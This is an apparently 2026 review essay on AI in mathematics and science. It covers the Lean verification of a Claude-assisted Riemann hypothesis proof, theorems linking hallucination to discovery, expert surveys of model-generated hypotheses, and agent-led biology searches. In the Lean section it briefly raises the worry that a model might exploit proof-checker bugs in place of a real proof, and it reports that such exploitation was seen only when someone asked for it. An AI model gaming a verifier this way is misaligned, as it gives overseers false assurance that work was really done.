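The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate for primes up to ten billion is off by at most about 92,000, out of 455 million. The actual error is about 3,100, but counting primes cannot show that the limit holds for every number. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which gives similar limits for primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

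Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. In the announcement, excerpted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. He also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work also drew on an earlier result from OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks, from that result on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

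One example shows what Claude added. The proof builds on a method that Stepanov used for a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each zero as many times as it is repeated. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at every point in some set, the set has at most 100 points. Repeated zeros make the limit strong, but they have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because finding them involves differentiation and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way.

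Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expects this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments.

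On this account, Claude supplied ideas as well as technical labour. The evidence for this division of work is the testimony of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he also says he has little mastery of some of the theory behind the later steps, which makes it more believable that the model produced them.

### What the Lean checks establish

The proof has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody could check it by reading. At the centre of Lean is the kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

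1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent programs compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

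A person needs to check the statement because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong theorem. For example, Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so a carelessly written statement involving division can be true for a reason its author never intended. Yates (2026) made a similar point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, writing on the day of the announcement that experts would still have to check exactly what the code proved.

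A proof could also contain a hidden assumption. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that these theorems rely on and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives similar results.

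The checkers could still have been faulty. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in newly discovered bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone had asked it to. He had just built a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. So many independent checkers agree that there is no reasonable doubt the theorem is true.

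The checks do not show why the theorems are true. Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He had produced one with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he considered it unreadable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that passed the same kinds of checks. It had about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the original length was not needed for the argument.

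Rubinstein is trying to write an account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for them. The unit distance proof was much easier to understand. Mathematicians had a version a few pages long when OpenAI announced the result, and Sawin could improve the bound because he understood the argument.

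### Other results of 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) describes ten results that solve long-standing problems or make substantial progress on them, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. The company says the unit distance proof had by then inspired further work.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down. OpenAI announced in September that a model had helped it solve the problem. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the announcement led to a dispute over credit. Williams reports that on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes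 result.

### Is this still approximate retrieval?

Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. That description has several possible meanings, and the new theorems are stronger evidence against some of them than others.

The claim that models find answers already in their training text describes the October 2025 episode but not the later proofs, because no text contained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

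It could also mean that models blend likely phrases regardless of whether one step follows from another. A long proof is a hard test of this, because mistakes compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. With its largest budget, OpenAI's model succeeded half the time. To do that on a proof with 200 essential steps, a model would have to get about 99.7% of the steps right, or find and correct most of its mistakes. Text that only resembles a proof would almost never be valid from beginning to end.

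The most defensible version of this account is that models combine methods from their training text, guided by what has worked before. This fits the unit distance proof well, but it also fits much of human mathematics. Erdős built his grid by combining Pythagoras's theorem with known facts about sums of two squares, and the companion paper combined the model's idea with older theorems. This version therefore doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians, and it doesn't predict which problems models will fail to solve.

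A defender of Kambhampati's view could reasonably reply that much of the models' success comes from checking. A model can guess freely if something else discards the wrong guesses, and Kambhampati has said that the best systems owe part of their success to software that verifies their output. This is clearly true of AlphaEvolve. It is less convincing for the unit distance problem, where OpenAI says no outside program guided the model's search. Lean can reject a false step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't propose that a chain should have √X links. Checking also isn't enough if the model's guesses are poor. If each of 100 steps offered only two plausible options, there would be about 10³⁰ possible paths, far too many to try.

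The defender can also argue that we hear about the problems that happen to suit models. OpenAI picked the unit distance result out of a collection, and by Gowers's measure it was probably easier to find than its fame suggested. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that people had for decades named it as the mathematical result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a solution until the 2040s.

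In May, Rybin found only minor signs that models come up with new ideas and definitions, and no impressive examples. The chain of theta lifts looks like an impressive example. Mathematicians will have to compare the argument with earlier work to judge how new it is, as the companion paper did for the unit distance proof. Rubinstein has begun this comparison by listing the published results that the Lean proof uses, but the thirteen statements in his draft still have no proof that people can follow.

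## Why a model that proposes new facts also proposes false ones

Mathematicians can use proofs from a model that also makes many wrong guesses, because checking exposes the wrong ones. Few claims about the physical world are as easy to check, so it matters how many of a model's new claims are likely to be false. One approach starts from an old statistical question: after many observations, how likely is the next one to be something new?

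### Counting what has appeared once

Suppose 1,000 documents each contain one fact. Some facts appear in many documents, and 120 appear in only one. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of documents. Here it gives a 12% chance that the next document from the same source will contain a fact not in the collection.

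The estimate works because the next document should be about as likely to state a new fact as one removed at random from the 1,000. The removed document's fact would be new to someone who had read the other 999 only if none of them stated it, which is true of 120 of the 1,000. The estimate therefore gives the total probability of the unseen facts, known as the missing mass, without any knowledge of what they are.

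### The hallucination bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to language models. The result covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can get systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, right from a general rule.

The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in a similar sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that probability in the source of its training text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because it rewards matching the probabilities of real text.

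If 12% of what the source produces is unseen facts, a calibrated model has to put at least about 12% of its own probability on unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, since a person who ate one lunch on Tuesday could have eaten thousands of others. Nearly all of that 12% therefore goes to false statements. For n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

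hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and the Good–Turing estimate is 12%, then the model hallucinates at least 0.12 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or 11.3%, of the time. With only 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

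The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from one unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that everything in them is true. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that false statements far outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

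Under these assumptions, nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate. A program that repeats training facts 88% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 12% is nearly calibrated and hallucinates at most 12% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A model that only writes "yay" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated and useless. Training after pretraining can also reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. The theory also does not explain why models invent journal references. Most papers appear in many lists and indexes, so few of them are facts seen only once. The cause may instead be a model's limited capacity.

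Prompts can raise or lower the rate of false statements. A prompt that already contains the facts leaves the model little to invent, while one that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true continuation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to prompts and to models that reason or search. In its example, three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

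### Giving up calibration does not help

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being uncalibrated. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, it can avoid hallucinating only by never making statements that go beyond its training data.

Suppose there are a billion unseen statements and at most 1,000 of them are true. Any one of them then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, however the model chose it. So, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. More training text would not change this as long as true statements remained so rare among the unseen ones.

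They also ran a small experiment with programs that predict the next word by counting short sequences in 2,350 customer reviews. The more new text a program produced, the more of its output a human judge and four language models rejected as not a review. This is weak evidence about modern models, because such simple programs often produce nonsense.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that discovery is almost impossible for people as well as models. Its weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. A chemist who knows about sodium chloride and potassium chloride would consider rubidium chloride far more likely to exist than a random combination of elements.

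### The frontier

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop that assumption for some statements. They divide all possible statements into three bands:

1. The observed band contains the statements in the training data.
2. The candidate band, or frontier, contains unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling. Each is true with a probability between α and β.
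3. The arbitrary band contains all other unseen statements. The original assumptions still apply here, so almost all of them are false.

A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement the model proposes is true. Then

expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

The model makes one discovery for every hallucination if half the proposed candidates are true, and one for every nine hallucinations if a tenth are true. Values of γ near 1 correspond to safe, incremental science, and values near 0 to ambitious science with many failures.

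The formula mostly restates what it means for a tenth of the candidates to be true. It does not determine the rate, because γ depends on which candidates the model picks. On a frontier with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a model that picks well could improve its odds from 1:9 to 1:1.

The scheme also does not account for the effort of working things out. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement obvious if the training data already determine that it is true. By that standard, Fermat's Last Theorem was obvious before anyone proved it, since it follows from axioms mathematicians already knew. The theory is better suited to facts about materials or genes, which nobody can derive from what is already written down.

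The next step connects discovery to the Good–Turing estimate, μ. Some of the model's new statements miss the frontier and fall in the arbitrary band, and ρ is the share that do. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, the bounds are approximately

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected share of output that is discoveries ≤ βμ

With μ = 12%, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, discoveries make up between 0.7% and 6% of the output. Both limits rise in proportion to μ. If many facts in the training data appear only once, the source probably has many more that have not appeared at all, and a model that matches the source will often produce statements that were not in its training data. A calibrated model must therefore hallucinate for the same reason that it can make discoveries. In practice α and β are hard to estimate, so the theory predicts the trend but not the exact share of discoveries.

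### Experiments with materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the trend by training two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, on data in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once.

In the first task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact material. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models' knowledge ended in mid-2024. The researchers counted an example as "seen once" if no other training example had the same set of elements, and varied the share of such examples from 0% to 100%. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude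 Opus 5.

With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when none of the examples had a set of elements that appeared only once, 22.5% when half did, and 27.8% when all did. The standard errors were below one percentage point, so the overall rise is unlikely to be chance, but most of it came between half and all.

In the second task, each model received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and had to propose a single edit that would change gene-regulating activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. A sequence counted as seen once if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with written reasoning. Again, both models recovered more correct edits as the share of sequences seen once rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

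Variety in the training data is an alternative explanation. To test it, the researchers built sets of 10,000 materials that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements but differed in how many combinations appeared only once. That number ranged from zero, with two examples of every combination, to 4,000, with six examples of each of the other 1,000. The model still made more discoveries when more combinations appeared only once, so the number of different combinations can't be the whole explanation.

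Calibration mattered too, as the theory predicts. When the model went through the second set of materials three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened as the share of one-off examples rose, and having more of them no longer helped.

The theorem and these experiments are less closely linked than they appear. In the theorem, a fact seen once is a single statement, but the materials experiment tracks combinations of elements, so two different iron oxides count as a repeat even if each formula appears only once. The task is also easier than finding an unknown material, because the model receives the crystal structure of the answer. Without the structure, the success rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6%, though the benefit of one-off examples stayed about the same.

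The predicted trade-off appeared only on unseen materials from the 2024 database, where discoveries and hallucinations rose together. On the 2025 materials, the test that most resembles real discovery, training sets with more one-off examples led to more discoveries and fewer hallucinations, and 98% to 99% of the model's output was new regardless of the training set. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of elements in the later materials, which the theorem does not cover.

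### The "Novelty Horizon"

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make the much stronger claim that language models cannot produce valid scientific data beyond their training distribution. They place a task beyond a model's horizon if its answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, if it needs causal reasoning that the model has not learned as correlations, or if it concerns something that became known only after training.

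Their evidence comes from one electrical circuit and, as far as they specify, one model, GPT-5.2. Earlier experiments had measured the voltage and current during a ten-minute short circuit protected by diodes. The researchers asked the model to write a program that generates such measurements, first giving it only the supply's nominal voltage and current, then the full experimental procedure. They also asked it to write the numbers directly.

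The invented data were clearly wrong. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real circuit averaged 0.91 volts and 8.5 amps. The first program gave 2.5 volts and 50 amps, and the second gave 0.05 volts and 4.9 amps. The invented noise also lacked the slow drift of a real sensor. These errors are a good reason not to substitute a model's invented readings for measurements.

The general conclusion does not follow, partly because Kimuya and colleagues assume it when they define tasks beyond the horizon as ones the model cannot reliably perform. The three conditions therefore need independent support. The first condition would rule out almost everything, since nearly any new prompt lies outside the convex hull. The third would rule out every new theorem, but models have proved several. GPT-5.2 itself helped solve an open Erdős problem in January 2026.

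Two of the tests are also flawed. The generated resistance equals voltage divided by current to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, and the paper treats this as proof of fakery. But the program calculated the resistance by dividing the voltage by the current, so the two could differ only by rounding error. The match therefore doesn't show whether the voltage and current had independent noise.

The other test compares the data with a modified version of Ohm's law. The researchers expected the real measurements to fit it with an R² above 0.95, but the values were −0.06 and −0.03, which means the law predicted the voltage slightly worse than using the average voltage would. Because the law doesn't fit the real data, it is a poor test of whether other data are real.

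The study also didn't ask any engineers to predict the readings. Someone who had never seen the circuit might also get the current and sensor noise wrong, and would normally measure them. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract and says it does not claim that models can never generate novel data.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems count every false statement as a hallucination, including one that the model offers as a guess. But if a model lists ten possible catalysts and says that none has been tested, it has not misled anyone if nine fail. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which researchers could often detect hallucinations from a model's probabilities or internal activity, so models may be able to learn to mark their guesses.

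The theorems also limit only what a model writes, not what people can discover by testing its output. If 1% of a model's candidates are true, independently of one another, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one true candidate. Testing the 99 false candidates for every true one takes time and money, in amounts that vary enormously between fields, but it doesn't prevent the discovery. Sampling fails if the model gives the right candidate almost no probability, just as training on rewards fails when no attempt succeeds.

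Test results also add information that was not in the training data. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new statements. Even an imperfect test can help a lot. Suppose a tenth of the candidates are true, and a quick test passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The odds that a candidate is true are 1:9 before the test and 2:1 once it passes. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise them to 36:1.

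## Research ideas and laboratory findings

Outside mathematics, scientists usually must choose which ideas to pursue long before they know which are true. A biologist with the money to test only one of ten hypotheses needs good hypotheses and a good way to choose among them. Language models can now supply both, and researchers have compared the models' hypotheses and choices with expert judgement and, in a few cases, with experiments.

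### Asking the authors

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons, starting from 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They left out the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing because its papers are a standard part of training text, and a model might repeat an answer from them.

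A model extracted each paper's central puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses, and a filter removed material that gave those hypotheses away. Then 26 language models, seven of them reasoning models, proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author received five proposals about their own paper. They rated each one for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue it. The study had 6,749 participating scientists. After the researchers excluded careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

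The researchers surveyed had written about the puzzles and knew them as well as almost anyone. But they knew the ideas came from AI, and they did not rate their own hypotheses for comparison. The survey therefore can't show whether models' ideas are better or worse than people's.

Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended about two and a half times as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on how novel they thought it was. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own work, although they rated these as less novel. The most cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue any of the ideas, even though they rated them no lower.

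### Few null hypotheses

In this study, a null hypothesis is a prediction that an expected effect is absent, such as "this drug does not change survival". The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did.

Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null hypotheses because they learned from the literature, and journals publish few null results. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model that matched the literature exactly would propose null hypotheses about as often as authors do. Part of the gap may come from how models choose their output. A model that always writes its most probable hypothesis will never write a kind with a probability of 0.8%. Training models to please users is another possible cause, but base models did not consistently propose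 more null hypotheses than models with that training.

The authors also had an advantage because many had probably seen preliminary results, which can reveal that an expected effect is missing. But the gap remained when models also received the paper's introduction or could search the web.

### How widely the ideas range

To measure variety, the researchers converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Hypotheses about the same paper from non-reasoning models were more alike than those from any other group. Someone who asks several such models for ideas will therefore get less variety than they might expect from the number of models. Hypotheses from reasoning models varied more, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of human authors' hypotheses. Model size alone didn't explain the difference between the two kinds of model. The measure is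 rough because it doesn't separate what a hypothesis is about from the mechanism it proposes.

Another way to widen the range is to search for unusual combinations directly. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model. There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three of them. The researchers gave each combination two scores:

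1. Coherence is the average log-probability of the blocks under a small transformer that had learned to predict which blocks appear together in papers. This is next-token prediction with ideas as the tokens.
2. Unavailability is high when no existing group of authors has a record of work close to the combination.

They put both scores on a common scale, weighted coherence by 0.3 and unavailability by 0.7, and kept the top 300 combinations. A language model then turned each into a short proposal. The result was more varied than 300 combinations chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even when those models were given their earlier picks. In blind ratings, the individual ideas scored at least as well.

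Artiles and colleagues also built the scores from papers published before 2025 and checked them against papers from that year. Combinations in the top-scoring 1% were 35.9 times as likely to appear in 2025 papers as chance would predict. For strictly new combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times. Predicting which familiar combinations will continue seems much easier than predicting new ones. The method covers only one field, where researchers can test many ideas on a computer.

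### Can a model judge an idea?

Having experts rank thousands of generated ideas would be expensive, so developers often use another language model to do it. Bao and colleagues compared three such judges with the experts. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' scores on any rating, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' scores. The judges placed nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the experts gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

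Two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated the novelty of the models' hypotheses and the authors' own on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. No expert rating in the study supports the higher scores for the models' hypotheses.

The researchers improved predictions of experts' judgements by training a model with 14 billion weights on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In biology, the model then picked the more novel of two new hypotheses, by the scientist's own ratings, 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for the best existing reward models. Human reviewers also often disagree. In the team's analysis of reviews from 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. The tasks differ too much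 for a close comparison, but both kinds of judgement are far less reliable than a verifier in mathematics. A system trained with these judgements as rewards would learn scientists' current taste, including their preference for familiar ideas.

### A change across 39 million papers

If scientists adopt ideas from models that rarely propose null hypotheses, fewer null results might be published. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged researchers to report failures. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that share fell sharply, with a larger drop in medicine, where research involving AI is more common. The range of topics in medicine also widened briefly, then narrowed.

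The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The data do not show which researchers used a model, or what for. Many medical studies published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed, so ideas from chatbots are unlikely to explain the earliest part of the rise. Researchers may have moved towards topics with large datasets, where real effects more easily reach statistical significance. Readers also can't tell from an abstract whether the researchers had predicted "no difference" or only found it.

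The researchers tested one alternative explanation by having a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content. The proportion of null statements stayed the same, so polishing alone probably didn't cause the rise. To establish the cause, someone would need to compare similar projects that are known to have used AI differently.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

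An earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), had suggested that models were more inventive than people. It compared research proposals written by experts in language technology with proposals from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from the AI. When the researchers averaged each reviewer's scores, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale and 0.73 higher for excitement. They scored 0.29 lower for feasibility, a difference that could be due to chance.

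In 2025 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas' lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

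A proposal can make an experiment sound exciting, but someone has to run the experiment to find out whether the method works and the comparison is fair. With 43 projects, the study is too small to rank human and AI ideas with confidence, but it is good evidence that ratings of proposals overstated the quality of the model's ideas. Those ideas came from a 2024 model, and nobody knows how much the ratings would drop for ideas from current models.

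Some of the apparent novelty may also have come from papers the reviewers did not know. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from an existing paper's method without acknowledging it. Plagiarism software missed these cases because the wording was new. This is approximate retrieval in Kambhampati's sense, and an ordinary reviewer who isn't looking for a source will easily mistake it for invention. Most of the proposals, however, had only some similarity to earlier work, as most human proposals do.

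### Google's AI co-scientist and borrowed tails

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist gives the system a research question in ordinary language, and several copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 model work on it in different roles. One uses published papers to propose hypotheses, one criticises them, one compares them in pairs and ranks them, and one combines and improves the best. The ranking is based on the model's assessments, not on experiments.

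José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tried the system on a question they had answered but not yet published. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage stores its DNA in a shell called a capsid and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail usually attaches only to certain species. Some mobile pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own capsids but no tails, yet nearly identical ones turn up in very different bacteria. The group wanted to know how cf-PICIs get into such different bacteria.

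The group's experiments had shown that cf-PICI capsids leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails from the phages of various species. These hybrid particles carry the DNA into new hosts. In two days the co-scientist produced a ranked list of hypotheses. The top hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages to reach more hosts, which was essentially the group's answer. Because that answer was unpublished, the system could not have retrieved it directly.

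News reports compared those two days with the decade the group had spent on the problem. But New Scientist pointed out that the system had received a 2023 paper by the group, whose title says that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the group thought the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

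Gowers's measure for proofs, the length of the hints an expert would need, is also useful here. The question included one hint, that there was something to explain, and the 2023 paper supplied another, that tails were involved. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from other species' phages. That step was not trivial, since the group had not made it when they wrote the paper. But it may have been easier for the system because the system overlooked the limit that the researchers had assumed. The group also spent much of its decade discovering cf-PICIs and showing experimentally what they do, work the system did not have to repeat.

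Artiles and colleagues point out that such systems usually start from a question or paper that a person supplies, so their output may reflect that person's view of what is worth asking. In this test, the scientists had chosen a question they knew had a good answer.

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested targeting three groups of proteins that affect how cells read their genes. Drugs against two of the three reduced signs of scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. The experiments came after the proposal, so their results could not have influenced it. According to New Scientist, however, a specialist objected that researchers already knew that such drugs act against scarring.

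### The search by 949 agents

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding in molecular biology that began with much less guidance. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use such enzymes against viruses.

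Copies of Claude Mythos 5 worked as agents, meaning they planned and ran tasks by themselves. One agent carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

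One report described a system in phage DNA that the company named ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a DNA sequence. An agent reading the raw DNA noticed the repeats, counted them, compared the system with known ones and searched the literature. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of repeats holds the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. But ART has none of the cas genes that normally accompany CRISPR repeats.

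Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory tests and found that the cell copies the repeats into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are unlikely to be inert. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown it editing a gene.

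How much the agents discovered therefore depends partly on what counts as a discovery. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known. The new part was the pattern around it. Some biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than finding out what it does. They seem right about the difficulty, and ordinary software has long been able to detect repeats in DNA. But someone still has to decide where to look and recognise that a result is unusual. The agents did both across a very large database, and reduced 3,564 candidates to a list a person could read in a day or two.

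Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the discovery autonomous and says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". That may be accurate for the 21.5 hours, but people chose the enzyme family to search. The same team also works on training Claude in biology, so some expert knowledge may have reached the agents through training. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Finkelstein thinks such AI systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them.

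### Had someone found the pattern before?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a 2026 article in The Irish Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

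Whether Mestre's team found the pattern first is a separate question from whether his conversations influenced the model. Dated drafts could settle the first question once others can examine them. Anthropic denies that the conversations influenced the model, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Recul reports that Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't demonstrate it. Mestre finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

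If his conversations did not reach the model, two groups found the same pattern independently, which is common in science and does not diminish the agents' work. If they did, the agents may have partly retrieved the result from a source that no outside search would find. Outsiders can't check whether the conversations reached the model because they can't inspect the training data. Searching published papers, the usual test for novelty, is therefore a weaker test for a company whose model also handles scientists' unpublished work.

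The two biology results provide evidence about different abilities. The co-scientist proposed a mechanism that experiments had already confirmed, but it had received most of the information it needed to do so. The agents had to find a starting point in raw data themselves, and they found a pattern whose mechanism is still unknown.

### Slow, costly and noisy answers

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain that mathematics has moved faster than biomedicine because checking a proof or a program costs almost nothing, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations matters more when every false candidate takes up weeks of laboratory time.

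A simple calculation shows what noise adds. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. A perfect answer carries at most one bit of information, so finding the true hypothesis takes at least log₂ 1,000, or about ten experiments. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, it carries at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

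and the researcher needs about 19 experiments. If each takes two weeks and depends on the last, that is about nine months. Few real experiments divide the possibilities so neatly, so the true number would usually be higher.

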